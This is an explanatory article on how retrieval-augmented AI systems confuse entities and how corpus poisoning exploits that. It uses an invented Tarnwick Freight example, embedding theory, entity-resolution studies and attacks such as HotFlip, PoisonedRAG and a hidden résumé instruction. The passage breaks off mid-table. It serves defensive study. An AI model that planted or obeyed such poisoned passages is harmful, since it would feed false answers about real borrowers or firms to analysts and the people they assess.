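# How manipulated embeddings and entity records mislead retrieval-based AI systems, and what defends against it

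## How a retrieval system decides which entity a question is about

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions in which a language model looks up stored text and writes its answer from what it finds. An organisation can use it to answer questions from its own files, or from facts newer than the model's training data. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) lists finance, healthcare, software and law among the fields that use RAG.

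Many questions in these fields concern an entity, meaning a particular person, company, account, security, vessel or other thing. A bank analyst may ask whether a certain borrower has missed payments, or a compliance officer whether a certain ship is under sanctions. The retrieved text must be about the right borrower or ship as well as relevant to the question. Mistaken identity is easy to overlook because the answer can be fluent, correctly cited and accurate about the wrong entity.

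Retrieval systems identify entities using some mix of embeddings and entity records. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, image or record so that related items lie close together. An entity record is the stored data that a system treats as describing one entity, such as a row in a customer table with a name, an address and a registration number. Distorting either can make the system answer about the wrong entity, or answer falsely about the right one. Both also fail without any attack. Evidence about these failures comes from laboratory attacks, accidental mix-ups in working systems, and deliberate manipulation discovered in practice. It is important to separate these types of evidence because an attack that works in an experiment may never have happened outside one.

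### From a document to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, software extracts the text of documents (contracts, news reports, web pages, internal notes) and cuts it into passages called chunks. Shah and colleagues explain that a single list of numbers for a long report would blur its details, because the report's main themes would swamp the one fact a user wants. The simplest method cuts the text at a fixed length and overlaps neighbouring chunks, so that a sentence on a boundary appears whole in at least one of them. OpenAI's *Vector Stores* reference page gives a default of 800 tokens per chunk with 400 tokens of overlap, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

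When a retrieval system splits a document into chunks, a chunk can lose the text that identifies its subject. For example, a chunk that reads "the company missed two payments in March" may no longer include the heading that named the company. Some systems therefore attach the document's title or a summary to every chunk.

An embedding model then turns each chunk into a list of numbers called a vector, and the system stores the vectors in an index built for finding nearby ones quickly. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, the guide to an older service that the company scheduled for shutdown in August 2026, gives a default of 256 numbers per chunk. When a question arrives, a component called the retriever embeds it and returns the stored items nearest to it. Many retrievers use one encoder for questions and another for documents, so the system can compute the document vectors in advance and only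 has to embed the question when it arrives.

The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here, q is the question's vector and d is the chunk's. The top of the fraction is their dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Some systems use the dot product q · d alone, which gives the same score when all vectors have length 1.

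Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG, write the whole retrieval step as

R(q, D) = Topₖ { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) }, for i = 1 to N

In this formula, q is the text of the question, D is a store of N documents, E is the encoder and σ is the similarity function. The retriever embeds the question, scores every document against it and keeps the k highest-scoring documents. The language model receives these top-k results along with the question and a fixed set of instructions.

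The score measures relatedness as the embedding model learned it, not identity, so two different companies in the same trade with nearly the same name count as related. The system retrieves only the k highest-scoring items, so an item that enters the top k displaces another.

Commercial products add further steps to this core process. According to Microsoft's guide to hybrid search, which combines embeddings with keyword matching, keywords work better for product codes, dates and people's names because a keyword index can find the exact string. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide describes how developers can set the weight of each kind of match. Both companies also offer to rewrite the question before searching. In Microsoft's agentic retrieval, a language model breaks the question and the conversation so far into several smaller searches. The string that the retriever embeds may therefore differ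 from the one the user typed, and a rewrite that drops "Ltd" or a customer number removes the detail that distinguished two entities.

The next step is reranking with a cross-encoder, a model that takes the question and one passage together. It can pick up negations and exact matches that are lost when the question and passage are turned into separate vectors. The model must run in full for every passage, which rules out using it to search a whole store, so engineers apply it only to the best candidates from the first search. Microsoft's reranker reorders the top 50, so it can move the right company's record from fortieth place to first, but it never processes a record in sixtieth place.

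Last, the language model writes the answer. OpenAI's older service passed it at most 20 chunks by default. In OpenAI's current version, the model triggers the search, so some answers may use no stored text. When a search does run, a fact missing from the chunks passed to the model can affect the answer only if the model learned it in training.

### From a record to an entity

The same lender will also hold structured data, such as a customer table, a payments ledger, a copy of the company register and perhaps a sanctions list. None of these has complete information about a borrower, so somebody has to join them. Entity resolution is the task of deciding which records describe the same entity. Entity linking is the task of deciding which known entity a name in a text or query refers to. *Heterogeneity in Entity Matching* (Moslemi, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) describes the difficulty common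 to both. Every mention of an entity, whether a table row, a phrase or a cropped image, corresponds to some real thing, but the mapping is unknown, and software can only infer it from how the mentions look.

*(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) describes the standard entity resolution pipeline in four stages. First, the software aligns the fields, so that a string such as "John Smith lives at 23 Main St W. in Durham, N.C." is split into fields such as house number, street, town and state. Second, candidate search, or blocking, groups records that look alike, for instance those that share a sex and a year of birth. This is necessary because a million records make about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare. Only records in the same group go on to the third stage, matching. The fourth stage merges the matched records into one representative record.

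Candidate search increasingly uses embeddings, so the two halves of a retrieval system share a weakness. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) describes such a pipeline, built at Walmart and tested on six public datasets of 864 to 5 million records. Its candidate search, called blocking, looked up each record's 20 nearest neighbours. On a music dataset, blocking with a single index missed 67 true pairs. No later adjustment could recover them, because the matching stage only compares the pairs it receives. Such a miss usually causes a false split, in which records of one entity stay separate as if they described several.

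The opposite error is a false merge, in which records of different entities are joined. Pavani and colleagues give the example of two restaurants named Sakura Sushi, one in Portland and one in Seattle, each with its own telephone number and address. Another record contains only the name "Sakura Sushi". Because it conflicts with neither restaurant, a matcher may link it to both, and a pipeline that treats links as transitive then merges the two restaurants without comparing them directly. This can happen without an attack, but a nearly empty record is also easy for an attacker to submit.

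Merging also requires a decision about which data to keep. Businesses usually maintain a golden record, the single authoritative version for each entity. *Autonomous ETL Pipelines for Salesforce M&A Consolidation*, a 2026 framework for combining the customer databases of merged firms, describes the golden record as relying on survivorship rules, which determine which source supplies each field, and a cross-reference that links every source's identifiers to the golden record's. If the rules take the address from the sales database, anyone who can edit that database can change the address in the golden record.

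A system can look up the finished record by name or by canonical identifier, a unique code such as a customer number, company registration number or vessel number. Names are poor keys because many people share them. Binette and Steorts cite a study of MEDLINE, the medical literature database, which found 15,980 publications by a "J. Lee" and at least one namesake for over two thirds of all authors. An identifier is better in principle because two records share it if and only if they describe the same entity. Real codes fall short of this. In North Carolina's public voter file, for example, one person can hold several registration numbers after moving or marrying.

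Systems combine the entity record and the document search in different ways. A careful design first identifies the company, then searches only the chunks tagged with its number. Simpler designs rely on similarity alone. OpenAI's guide to its older service listed filtering by custom metadata before the search as not yet available, so a developer who relied on that service alone could not restrict a search of a shared store to one company's number.

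### Two companies with nearly the same name

Two invented borrowers, Tarnwick Freight Ltd and Tarnwick Freight Services Ltd, have different owners and registration numbers. An analyst asks whether Tarnwick Freight Ltd has missed any loan payments, and the system returns the top two results.

| Stored item | Score for the question | Place before planting | Place after planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted note A | 0.95 | not in the store | 1 |
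| Planted note B | 0.93 | not in the store | 2 |
| Record of Tarnwick Freight Ltd (the right company) | 0.90 | 1 | 3 |
| Record of Tarnwick Freight Services Ltd (the namesake) | 0.88 | 2 | 4 |

Before any attack, both genuine records reach the language model. The correct one scores 0.02 higher, but that difference doesn't confirm which company the question is about. If each record includes the full legal name and registration number, the model has enough information to choose between them. If both give only the name "Tarnwick", the model may attribute one company's missed payments to the other.

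Now suppose an attacker adds two notes to the store, written so that their vectors lie closer to the question. The system retrieves these notes instead of the genuine records, which drop to third and fourth and never reach the model. The attacker hasn't deleted or altered anything, so an administrator who opens the record of Tarnwick Freight Ltd will find it intact. A more careful language model would not necessarily help, because it has no genuine record to compare the notes with. The damage depends on how the notes are worded. They might report a made-up default by the right company, describe the namesake's troubles under a shortened name, or contain nothing useful, so that the model reports that it found no record.

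Small changes to the settings alter the outcome. If the system retrieves 20 results instead of two, both genuine records stay in, and the attacker must get the model to favor the planted notes over them instead of keeping them out. A minimum score of 0.89 would make things worse by removing the namesake and keeping both planted notes. A reranker that takes 50 candidates would receive all four items and might restore the right order, but notes written to answer this question could also rank well. Restricting the search to the company's registration number would exclude the notes only if the attacker cannot attach that number to them.

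The scores are made up, and it would take experiments to find out how easily a real attacker can reach 0.95. Researchers call the technique corpus poisoning. The attacker adds or alters stored documents so that the retriever returns them for queries the attacker chose.

### What an attacker can write to

Planting notes requires write access to the document store. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of layered defences, notes that vector databases commonly serve many writers at once, and that a search library such as FAISS does not track who owns a document or who may add one, so the surrounding software has to enforce those rules. A store that ingests web pages, support tickets or supplier paperwork accepts text from strangers by design. However, experiments generally assume write access rather than demonstrate it. *ToxicRAG* (2026) assumes an attacker who can add one document for each target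 question but cannot change existing documents, and it does not establish whether a particular deployment would allow even that.

An attacker can mislead a retrieval system through more than its documents. The table lists five things an attacker might be able to change and the errors that could result from each.

| Write access to | Wrong entity | Missing entity | False facts about the right entity |
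|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | A planted text presents the namesake's affairs as the answer | Planted texts fill the top-k results | A planted text makes a false claim about the right company |
| Stored vectors | The namesake's chunk moves next to questions about the right company | The right company's chunk moves out of reach | Not from vectors alone, since the returned text is unchanged |
| The embedding model | Certain questions land near the wrong company's chunks | Certain questions land far from the right chunks | Only if false text is already in the store |
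| Entity records | A false merge or an altered name leads the lookup to another company | A false split or a changed identifier hides part of the data | An overwritten field, or a merged record with the namesake's debts in it |
| The query | Added words pull the search towards another company | Added words push the right record out of the top-k results | Usually only with planted text, or with instructions hidden in the added words |

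Three of the five routes can distort which text the system selects but cannot supply a false statement on their own, so some attacks combine routes. *PIDP-Attack* (2026) appends a suffix to any question the user asks and plants a few passages that match the suffix, which makes an unrelated question return the attacker's chosen answer. Among the routes that bypass the document store, only entity records can supply a false statement themselves, because a changed field can be false and still carry the authority of the customer database.

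What an attacker can do depends on their knowledge of the system as well as their access to it. In the black-box setting of *TriShieldRAG*, the attacker knows the target question and can write to the store, but knows nothing about the embedding model. A white-box attacker also knows that model and can compute how each change in wording affects the score. A success rate measured with white-box knowledge therefore overstates what an outsider could do to a system whose embedding model is secret.

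Research has covered the five routes unevenly. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 attack papers by the point where the attack first acts. In 42 of them, the attacker poisons stored knowledge before retrieval. Another 16 cover extracting private data, 5 cover manipulating the retrieval step itself through the query, the ranking or the retriever, and 1 covers exploiting the retrieved context. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study, not how often criminals use each attack. The survey also separates attacks on questions known in advance from attacks with a broader target, such as every future question about a chosen entity. The broader group has 31 of the 64 papers, including those on bulk data extraction. Broader attacks are more worrying for a company's reputation or a borrower's credit file, because an attacker will rarely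 know the analyst's exact wording.

### How OWASP classifies the risks

OWASP, an open security community, maintains a list of risks for applications built on language models. The eighth of ten entries in its 2025 list, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, gives five examples: unauthorised access to embeddings, leaks and contradictions between data sources that share one database, reconstruction of text from embeddings, data poisoning, and unwanted changes in the model's behaviour after retrieval.

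Data poisoning is the example that fits the Tarnwick case. OWASP's description is broad enough to cover both malicious and accidental poisoning, and it names insiders and unverified data providers among the sources. Its hypothetical scenario is a résumé with white text on a white background that instructs a screening system to recommend the candidate. This fits the entry somewhat awkwardly, because OWASP lists such instructions separately as prompt injection (LLM01). Manipulated embedding data also appears under data and model poisoning (LLM04), and a tampered embedding model from an outside supplier would fit the supply chain entry (LLM03).

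The LLM08 entry covers entity records less well. It mentions contradictions between combined sources and "data mismatch errors", but not false merges, false splits or overwritten identifiers. An organisation could work through all five of the entry's examples without checking whether its customer table has merged two borrowers into one record.

The five examples also involve different security properties. Xu and colleagues use the traditional division into integrity, availability and confidentiality. An attack violates integrity when it makes the system produce or act on content the attacker chose, availability when it keeps legitimate questions from being answered, and confidentiality when it exposes private data. Wrong entities and false facts are integrity failures. A missing entity is also an integrity failure if the system answers anyway, but it is closer to an availability failure if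 the system refuses. Embedding inversion, which recovers private source text from stored vectors, breaches confidentiality but does not affect which entity the system chooses.

OWASP's revised 2026 list ranks vector and embedding weaknesses ninth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, and the entry still covers poisoned retrieval results, data extraction and poor separation between customers. OWASP (2026) reports that it based the new edition on thousands of real security incidents as well as expert opinion. Its announcement gives no count for each risk, so the ranking doesn't show how often anyone has attacked a retrieval store.

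## Why embeddings confuse different entities even without an attacker

Embedding scores measure how related two texts are, not whether they refer to the same entity, so a retrieval system can pick the wrong company even when every document in the store is genuine. Identifying entities requires embeddings that place different spellings of one name close together and different entities that share a name far apart.

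*Domain-Specific Text Embedding Models for Entity Resolution* (Narayana, Srivardhani and Konda, 2026) gives an example of two records for the same business: "Horizon Technologies Limited" at Suite 4, 28 King Street, London, and "Horizon Technologies Ltd" at Ste 4, 28 King St, London. A Horizon Technologies Limited on Queen Street in Manchester counts as a different business in the paper's data, although its name is identical to the one in the first record. A general embedding model will tend to score the first record as highly similar to both of the others.

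### Relatedness and identity

Developers train an embedding model by pairing a question with a passage that answers it, then adjusting the model so that this pair scores higher than the same question paired with other passages, called negatives. The easiest negatives to obtain are the passages that belong to other questions in the same training batch. Shah and colleagues explain that a model learns only the distinctions that training requires, and that random negatives mostly teach it to separate broad topics. A batch will rarely contain both a question about one freight company's debts and a passage about the debts of another company with the same name, so the model gets little training in telling the two companies apart.

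Developers can also train the model with hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the right answer but are wrong. They are commonly taken from the top results of a keyword search. Hard negatives teach the model finer distinctions, but which distinctions it learns depends on the negatives used. Unless the training data include entities that share a name and are labeled as different, training does not specifically teach the model to give a changed house number more weight than a changed adjective.

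Comparing spelling doesn't measure identity either. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, notes that a standard spelling comparison gives "Robert" and "Roberta" a similarity of 0.97, but "Robert" and "Bob" only 0.50. Robert and Roberta are probably two people, while Bob may well be Robert. Telling whether two names refer to the same person requires other information, such as a birth year or a customer number.

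### What a single vector leaves out

Even a short text can lose details when a model turns it into one vector. In an example from *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025), a popular embedding model scored two captions against the query "watermelon". It gave 0.60 to a caption about a basket of fruit with lettuce, kiwis and cherry tomatoes, and 0.55 to one about a tricycle loaded with watermelons. The first caption scored higher because its general theme of fruit outweighed the exact word in the second.

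One possible explanation is that vectors are too short to hold all the distinctions. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, worked out how many numbers, or dimensions, a vector needs if a store of n documents is to be able to return every possible set of k results. They required the right documents to outscore the rest by at least 2γ, and proved that the number of dimensions d must satisfy

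d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. The proof is a packing argument. If two questions call for different sets, there is some pair of documents that they must rank in opposite orders, each by the full gap. This forces the two question vectors to lie at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the question vectors therefore cannot overlap, and they all lie inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. At most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ of them fit. With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, the bound is 52 dimensions for sets of ten results and 3,296 for sets of a thousand.

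For looking up one company (k = 1), the same formula gives a much lower bound of 6 dimensions for a million records. That is only a minimum, and more may be needed, but *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves that embeddings can reach their best possible quality in a dimension that grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. Current models use hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so having too few probably isn't the main reason they confuse two companies.

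The experiments by Weller and colleagues also suggest that training is the bigger problem. They wrote 50,000 short profiles of people and their likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?", each with two correct profiles. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct profiles into their top 100 results. BM25, a keyword formula that gives extra weight to rare words shared by the question and the document, was close to perfect. When the researchers cut the store to 46 profiles, they could fit every required combination into 12 dimensions by adjusting the vectors directly, but the best embedding model found fewer than 60% of the correct profiles in its top two results. Training one model on similar questions barely helped. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) gives a theoretical reason by proving that a good encoder can be hard to learn from data even when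 suitable vectors exist.

Weller and colleagues gave all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions to the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro as a reranker, and it answered every question correctly. The information was therefore in the text, but compressing each profile into one vector had lost it or made it unusable.

### Rare names

The best-known early evidence on names comes from EntityQuestions, a benchmark that Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*. They turned 24 types of facts from Wikidata, a public database of entities, into simple questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" They then tested DPR, a popular embedding system at the time, by checking whether the answer appeared in the top 20 Wikipedia passages it retrieved. DPR had been trained on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google.

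| Questions | DPR | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1% | 64.4% |
| EntityQuestions, average | 49.7% | 72.0% |
| "Where was [person] born?" | 25.4% | 75.3% |
| "Who is [person]'s child?" | 19.2% | 85.0% |

DPR did well on the most famous entities and much worse on obscure ones. Fame made less difference to BM25, which only needs the name to appear in the passage. DPR's weakness on obscure entities is worrying for business use because most customers, suppliers and borrowers are obscure.

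Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) DPR on birthplace questions about other people raised its accuracy on that type of question from 25.4% to about 74%. But its accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 80.1% to 62.8%, and its average on EntityQuestions reached only 56.2%. Retraining only the passage encoder raised birthplace accuracy to 72.8%, compared with 45.4% for retraining only the question encoder. The original embeddings of passages about different people's birthplaces were close together, and changing the question embeddings could not separate them. An organisation that wants this improvement therefore has to re-embed all its stored passages.

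DPR is old, so these scores are weak evidence about current products. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested eight more recent retrievers and found that some entities were still persistently hard to retrieve. For each entity, they used related entities as queries, such as "Romanesque architecture" for a church in that style, and counted how often the right entity ranked in the top 50 of 800 candidates. Random ordering would succeed 6% of the time. Contriever, a widely used retriever, averaged about 11%, although stronger models did considerably better. Using only the entities' vectors, a small statistical model could predict which entities would be hard to retrieve, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78 between predicted and measured scores.

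The test concerns finding related entities, so a retriever could do badly on it and still find a company by its exact name. It still shows that an organisation can look for blind spots before using a store. Adding background text about the hard entities improved search on three other benchmarks by an average of 4.5 points out of 100.

### The granularity dilemma

If training caused the problem, more detailed training should fix it. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* tested this with 404 short search phrases and 3,024 image captions, and its researchers judged the relevance of every phrase-caption pair. They measured nDCG@10, scaled here from 0 to 100, which is highest when the most relevant results come first in the top ten. Existing embedding models scored between 76 and 87, against 67 for BM25. Model size did not reliably predict the score, since one model with 0.1 billion parameters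 beat a related model 15 times larger.

The overall lead did not hold on the simplest queries. BGE, a small embedding model, did better than BM25 on 28% of queries that named a single thing and worse on 40%. On queries with several conditions, such as a person harvesting cabbages in a field, it did better on 73% and worse on 7%.

The researchers then fine-tuned BGE on keywords that a language model had extracted from other captions. Its score on the caption test rose from 78.86 to 88.57, but its score on a separate test of video search fell from 69.91 to 61.58. For a query about the Chinese edition of season 2 of the television show *Alone*, the tuned model could put too much weight on "season 2" or "Chinese" and too little on the show itself. The paper calls this the granularity dilemma, meaning that an embedding that captures fine details can fail to reflect which part of the text matters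 most. Adding summaries to the keywords raised the scores to 91.83 on captions and 65.16 on videos, but the video score was still below the original 69.91.

The queries were everyday concepts, so the effect may be larger or smaller for personal or company names. But the same trade-off appeared in EntityQuestions with a different model, language and kind of question. A company that fine-tunes its only embedding model to recognise customers should check whether ordinary document search has worsened.

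### Fine-tuning for identity

Narayana and colleagues trained a model directly to recognise whether records describe the same entity. They generated artificial records of businesses and people and grouped them into triplets, each with a reference record, a variant of that record, and a similar record of a different entity. Training penalised the model whenever the variant did not score at least 0.30 higher than the different entity's record. They used 6,130 triplets for training and 2,000 for testing, and no entity appeared in both sets.

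They tested two popular models before and after this training, counting how often the true match led by a given margin.

| Model | Lead of at least 0.10 | Lead of at least 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| BGE, before | 60.85% | 15.25% |
| BGE, after | 98.60% | 92.70% |
| MiniLM, before | 64.25% | 37.85% |
| MiniLM, after | 93.10% | 83.10% |

These are large gains from a small amount of data, and they show that the original models' confusion isn't inherent in embeddings. But the gains are probably larger than a bank would see with its own customers, because the training and test records came from the same generator and the test measured the same margin that training had rewarded. The study did not test whether the tuned models became worse at ordinary search.

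Two names and a shared address are sometimes not enough for any embedding model to tell whether two records describe the same firm. In two of the labeled examples, the names differ only by a missing letter. "Cenuay & Kin" is labeled a different firm from "Cenquay & Kin" at the same address, while "Socety of Talnori specialty milling" is labeled the same firm as "Society of Talnori specialty milling". A person might guess that "Socety" is a typing error because "society" is a common word, but there is no such clue in an invented company name. In a real customer table, "Cenuay" could be a mistake or a separate company.

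Whether two records count as the same entity also depends on the purpose of the search. The training data treat one company name at two addresses as two entities, which suits a team that keeps a record for each branch. A lender needs the legal entity that owes the money, so the London and Manchester offices may be the same borrower. A model trained on this data would make the lender's search more likely to treat one borrower as two.

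### Comparing letters instead of meanings

Character-based matching avoids some of these errors. It breaks names into short runs of letters, called n-grams, and scores two names by how many they share. "Montegomery" shares most of its n-grams with "Montgomery", so the pair scores high despite the typo, whereas an embedding model may not place the two close together. Embeddings work better for "OKC" and "Oklahoma City", which have no n-grams in common.

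Dasanaike compared the methods on real names. In one test, the methods searched a million records for each of 2,000 North Carolina voters who had moved, using only name and birth year. In two others, they matched names in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Russian or Spanish to their English forms. The table gives the share of names for which the top-ranked candidate was correct.

| Test | Embeddings | Character n-grams | Combined system |
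|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who had moved | 93.6% | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| People, organisations and places across languages | 67.4% | 29.4% | 73.6% |
| Places across languages, from a second source | 73.1% | 49.6% | 81.2% |

Comparing character n-grams worked better than comparing embeddings when the names were in one alphabet and differed mainly by small errors. Embeddings worked much better across alphabets, even though the software converted the names to Latin letters before comparing n-grams. The combined system beat both every time, but it also included rerankers and a second spelling comparison, so its lead can't be credited to embeddings and n-grams alone.

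A separate experiment measured the effect of adding n-gram search to embeddings in the first search, which produced a shortlist of up to 60 candidates. The addition raised the share of true matches that made the shortlist from 91.2% to 92.8% in the first cross-language test and from 93.8% to 95.0% in the second. Final accuracy, averaged over all the tasks, including long texts, did not change.

Other studies of hybrid search also report modest average gains. In *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), a study of general search in Greek, combining BM25 with embeddings beat the better single method by 0.013 where embeddings were stronger and by 0.027 where BM25 was stronger. Averages can hide large differences between queries. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) gives two examples from code search, scored from 0 to 1. BM25 scored 1.00 and embeddings 0.33 on a query containing the rare function name "simplify_regexp",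 but BM25 scored 0.00 and embeddings 1.00 on a query made of common words. Customer numbers and unusual surnames are more like the function name than the common words.

Keyword search is particularly useful when documents resemble each other. *RARE* (2026), a benchmark for repetitive collections, found that embeddings' lead over BM25 narrowed on financial, legal and patent documents. But keyword search is vulnerable to changes in wording. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items in their 46 profiles with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while one embedding model's fell by 39%.

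Hybrid search is better at finding a missing record than at rejecting a similarly named entity. Every word of "Tarnwick Freight Ltd" also appears in "Tarnwick Freight Services Ltd", so a keyword search will rank both companies above unrelated ones but do little to separate them. A registration number in both the question and the record would separate them. In Dasanaike's simulations, adding other fields such as city, postcode and street improved every matching method, and with the full record the methods performed about equally well.

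### Where to set the cutoff

Many systems treat two records as the same entity when their similarity score exceeds a cutoff. This works only if every true match scores higher than every non-match. The MiniLM scores below come from examples that Narayana and colleagues published.

| Pair of records | Same entity? | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parisa Dervishi and "Parisa D.", same address | Yes | 0.719 | 0.706 |
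| Goran Valente and "Goran V.", same address | Yes | 0.764 | 0.633 |
| Zurivara & Kin in Nîmes and in Paris | No | 0.989 | 0.659 |
| Cenquay & Kin and "Cenuay & Kin", same address | No | 0.897 | 0.528 |

Before fine-tuning, both non-matches score higher than both true matches, so a cutoff low enough to accept Parisa accepts everything. Fine-tuning removes most of this overlap, but a cutoff of 0.65 still wrongly rejects Goran and wrongly accepts the Paris firm. Lowering it to 0.63 accepts Goran but still accepts the Paris firm, and raising it to 0.67 rejects both. Even if the tuned model ranks the right candidate first for each of these records, no single cutoff works for all of them.

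Separate cutoffs for businesses and people would help. Among the study's ten MiniLM examples, any cutoff from 0.66 to 0.80 separates matching from non-matching businesses after fine-tuning, and any from 0.59 to 0.63 does the same for people. Ten chosen examples can't show that these cutoffs would work for a whole customer table. The pass rates for the 2,000 test triplets can't show this either, because the test compares each true match only with its own non-match.

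Even a small overlap causes many errors when non-matches are common. Suppose a cutoff accepts 95% of true matches and 1% of namesakes, and a system checks 1,000 customers against 20 candidates each, only one of which is correct. It will accept 950 true matches and 190 of the 19,000 namesakes, so one in six accepted matches is wrong. These rates are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any large table.

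Changing the similarity measure can separate identical strings from similar ones without solving the problem of telling entities apart. Simon and Ewetz (2025), in *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis*, combined 50 names that all included some form of "John" with 10 relations, such as a person's birthplace. Under the dot product, scores for identical strings overlapped heavily with scores for similar ones, because a string's dot product with itself is its vector's squared length, which varies from string to string. Cosine similarity separated the two groups almost perfectly, but any string has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself. The experiment did not include two spellings of one name, which a customer database has to handle.

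A cutoff must also reject matches for entities that are not in the store. Dasanaike removed the true match for a fifth of the names and counted how often the combined system linked them to somebody else. It did so for 6.5% of these names in the voter test and 33.6% in the first cross-language test. These cutoffs were set using labelled examples of the same task. A fixed rule that needed no labels lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on average, but by 6.9 points on the voter test with missing matches, where it linked too many people to someone else's record. A cutoff copied from another project may therefore fail when an entity has no record.

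### A shorter distance for an attacker

These errors make an attacker's job easier. In the tests by Narayana and colleagues, the true match led by less than 0.10, or trailed, in 39% of cases for the original BGE model and 36% for MiniLM. In each of those cases, a 0.10 shift in the relative scores would be enough for the wrong entity to tie with the true match or outrank it. A namesake already scores close to the target and may score higher, so the attacker does not have to make an unrelated company look like the target.

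Fine-tuning cut those shares to 1.4% and 6.9%, which makes it a useful defence as well as a way to reduce accidental confusion. However, the test records contained ordinary variations, not wording chosen to defeat the model. An attacker who can write to the store can word records to try to widen any remaining overlap. The resulting errors may look like accidents, since the system already confuses some genuine records.

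## Documents written to be retrieved for a chosen name or topic

In text-based corpus poisoning, an attacker plants a passage worded to outrank genuine ones for questions about a chosen company, person or topic. In researchers' tests on their own copies of public datasets, success rates range from 0% to nearly 100%. Much of that range reflects differences in what they planted, which retriever they attacked and what they counted as a success.

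### Aiming one passage at many questions

Many attacks aim at a whole set of likely questions instead of one exact wording. For questions q₁ to qₙ, the attacker looks for the passage a with the highest average similarity:

maximise over a: (1/n) × [F(q₁) · G(a) + F(q₂) · G(a) + … + F(qₙ) · G(a)]

*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes an attack on retrievers that score a passage by the dot product of two embeddings, one from the question encoder F and one from the passage encoder G. The attacker has a sample of questions and plants a small number of passages, expecting them to be retrieved for other questions too.

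The dot product is linear, so the expression in the formula equals c · G(a), where c is the average of the question vectors. The attacker can therefore target c instead of a thousand separate questions. This also works for cosine similarity if the attacker first scales every question vector to length 1.

One passage can closely match many questions only if the questions' vectors lie close together. Suppose two questions have the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). A passage whose vector points midway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with each. If the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, no passage can score above 0.71 with both. Questions about one narrow subject are therefore easier to match with one passage than questions about everything in a store. To match a wide range of questions, attackers sort them into clusters and write one passage for each cluster.

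A planted passage with a high average score can still narrowly miss the top k for every question, because the retriever returns it only if it outscores the k-th best genuine passage for that question. Studies therefore usually report the share of questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top 10 or 20.

### How the search for words works

Calculating the target point is easy, but finding text that embeds there is harder because text can only change by whole tokens. The usual method starts with a passage and replaces tokens step by step. An attacker with the model's parameters can calculate a gradient, which estimates how each possible replacement would change the score without running the model on all of them. HotFlip (2018) relies on this estimate directly. Later methods use it to shortlist replacements, then run the model on each resulting passage and keep the best one.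 An attacker who can only query the model for embeddings can try random replacements and keep those that raise the score.

Attack success depends heavily on the search method. In *TROPT*, a software toolkit for such searches, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared 14 methods. HotFlip did significantly worse than all the others in attacks on language models, and the ranking was much the same when they repeated the comparison on corpus poisoning. Earlier poisoning studies often used HotFlip or a similar method, so a low success rate in those studies may reflect a weak search rather than a robust retriever.

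*Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced corpus poisoning. It used this kind of search and aimed to create hubs, passages that a retriever would return for almost any question. Against retrievers such as DPR, the attack succeeded more than half the time with up to 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the store. The same passages also worked in stores of financial documents and forum posts, on questions that had not been used to write them.

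The objective doesn't reward readable text, so the resulting passages are usually jumbles of words and word fragments, sometimes in several languages. They can push genuine records out of the top k, but they contain no claim for the language model to repeat.

### Getting a false answer as well as a false result

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions that a planted passage must meet to produce a chosen false answer. The passage must be among the k results retrieved for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the language model must give the false answer when the passage is its only context (the generation condition).

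The two conditions can conflict, because a persuasive false statement might not rank high enough to be retrieved, and a copy of the question would rank high but contain no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts, one for each condition. A language model wrote the part with the false statement. In the black-box version of the attack, the other part was the target question, since no text is more similar to a question than its own wording.

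The researchers planted five passages per question in a store of 2,681,468 texts, from which the system retrieved five texts for each question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the system gave the chosen false answer to 97 of 100 target questions. The table shows the results when the researchers left out one of the two parts. NQ is Natural Questions, and HotpotQA is a set of questions that require combining several facts.

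| Planted text | Planted share of results, NQ | False answers, NQ | Planted share of results, HotpotQA | False answers, HotpotQA |
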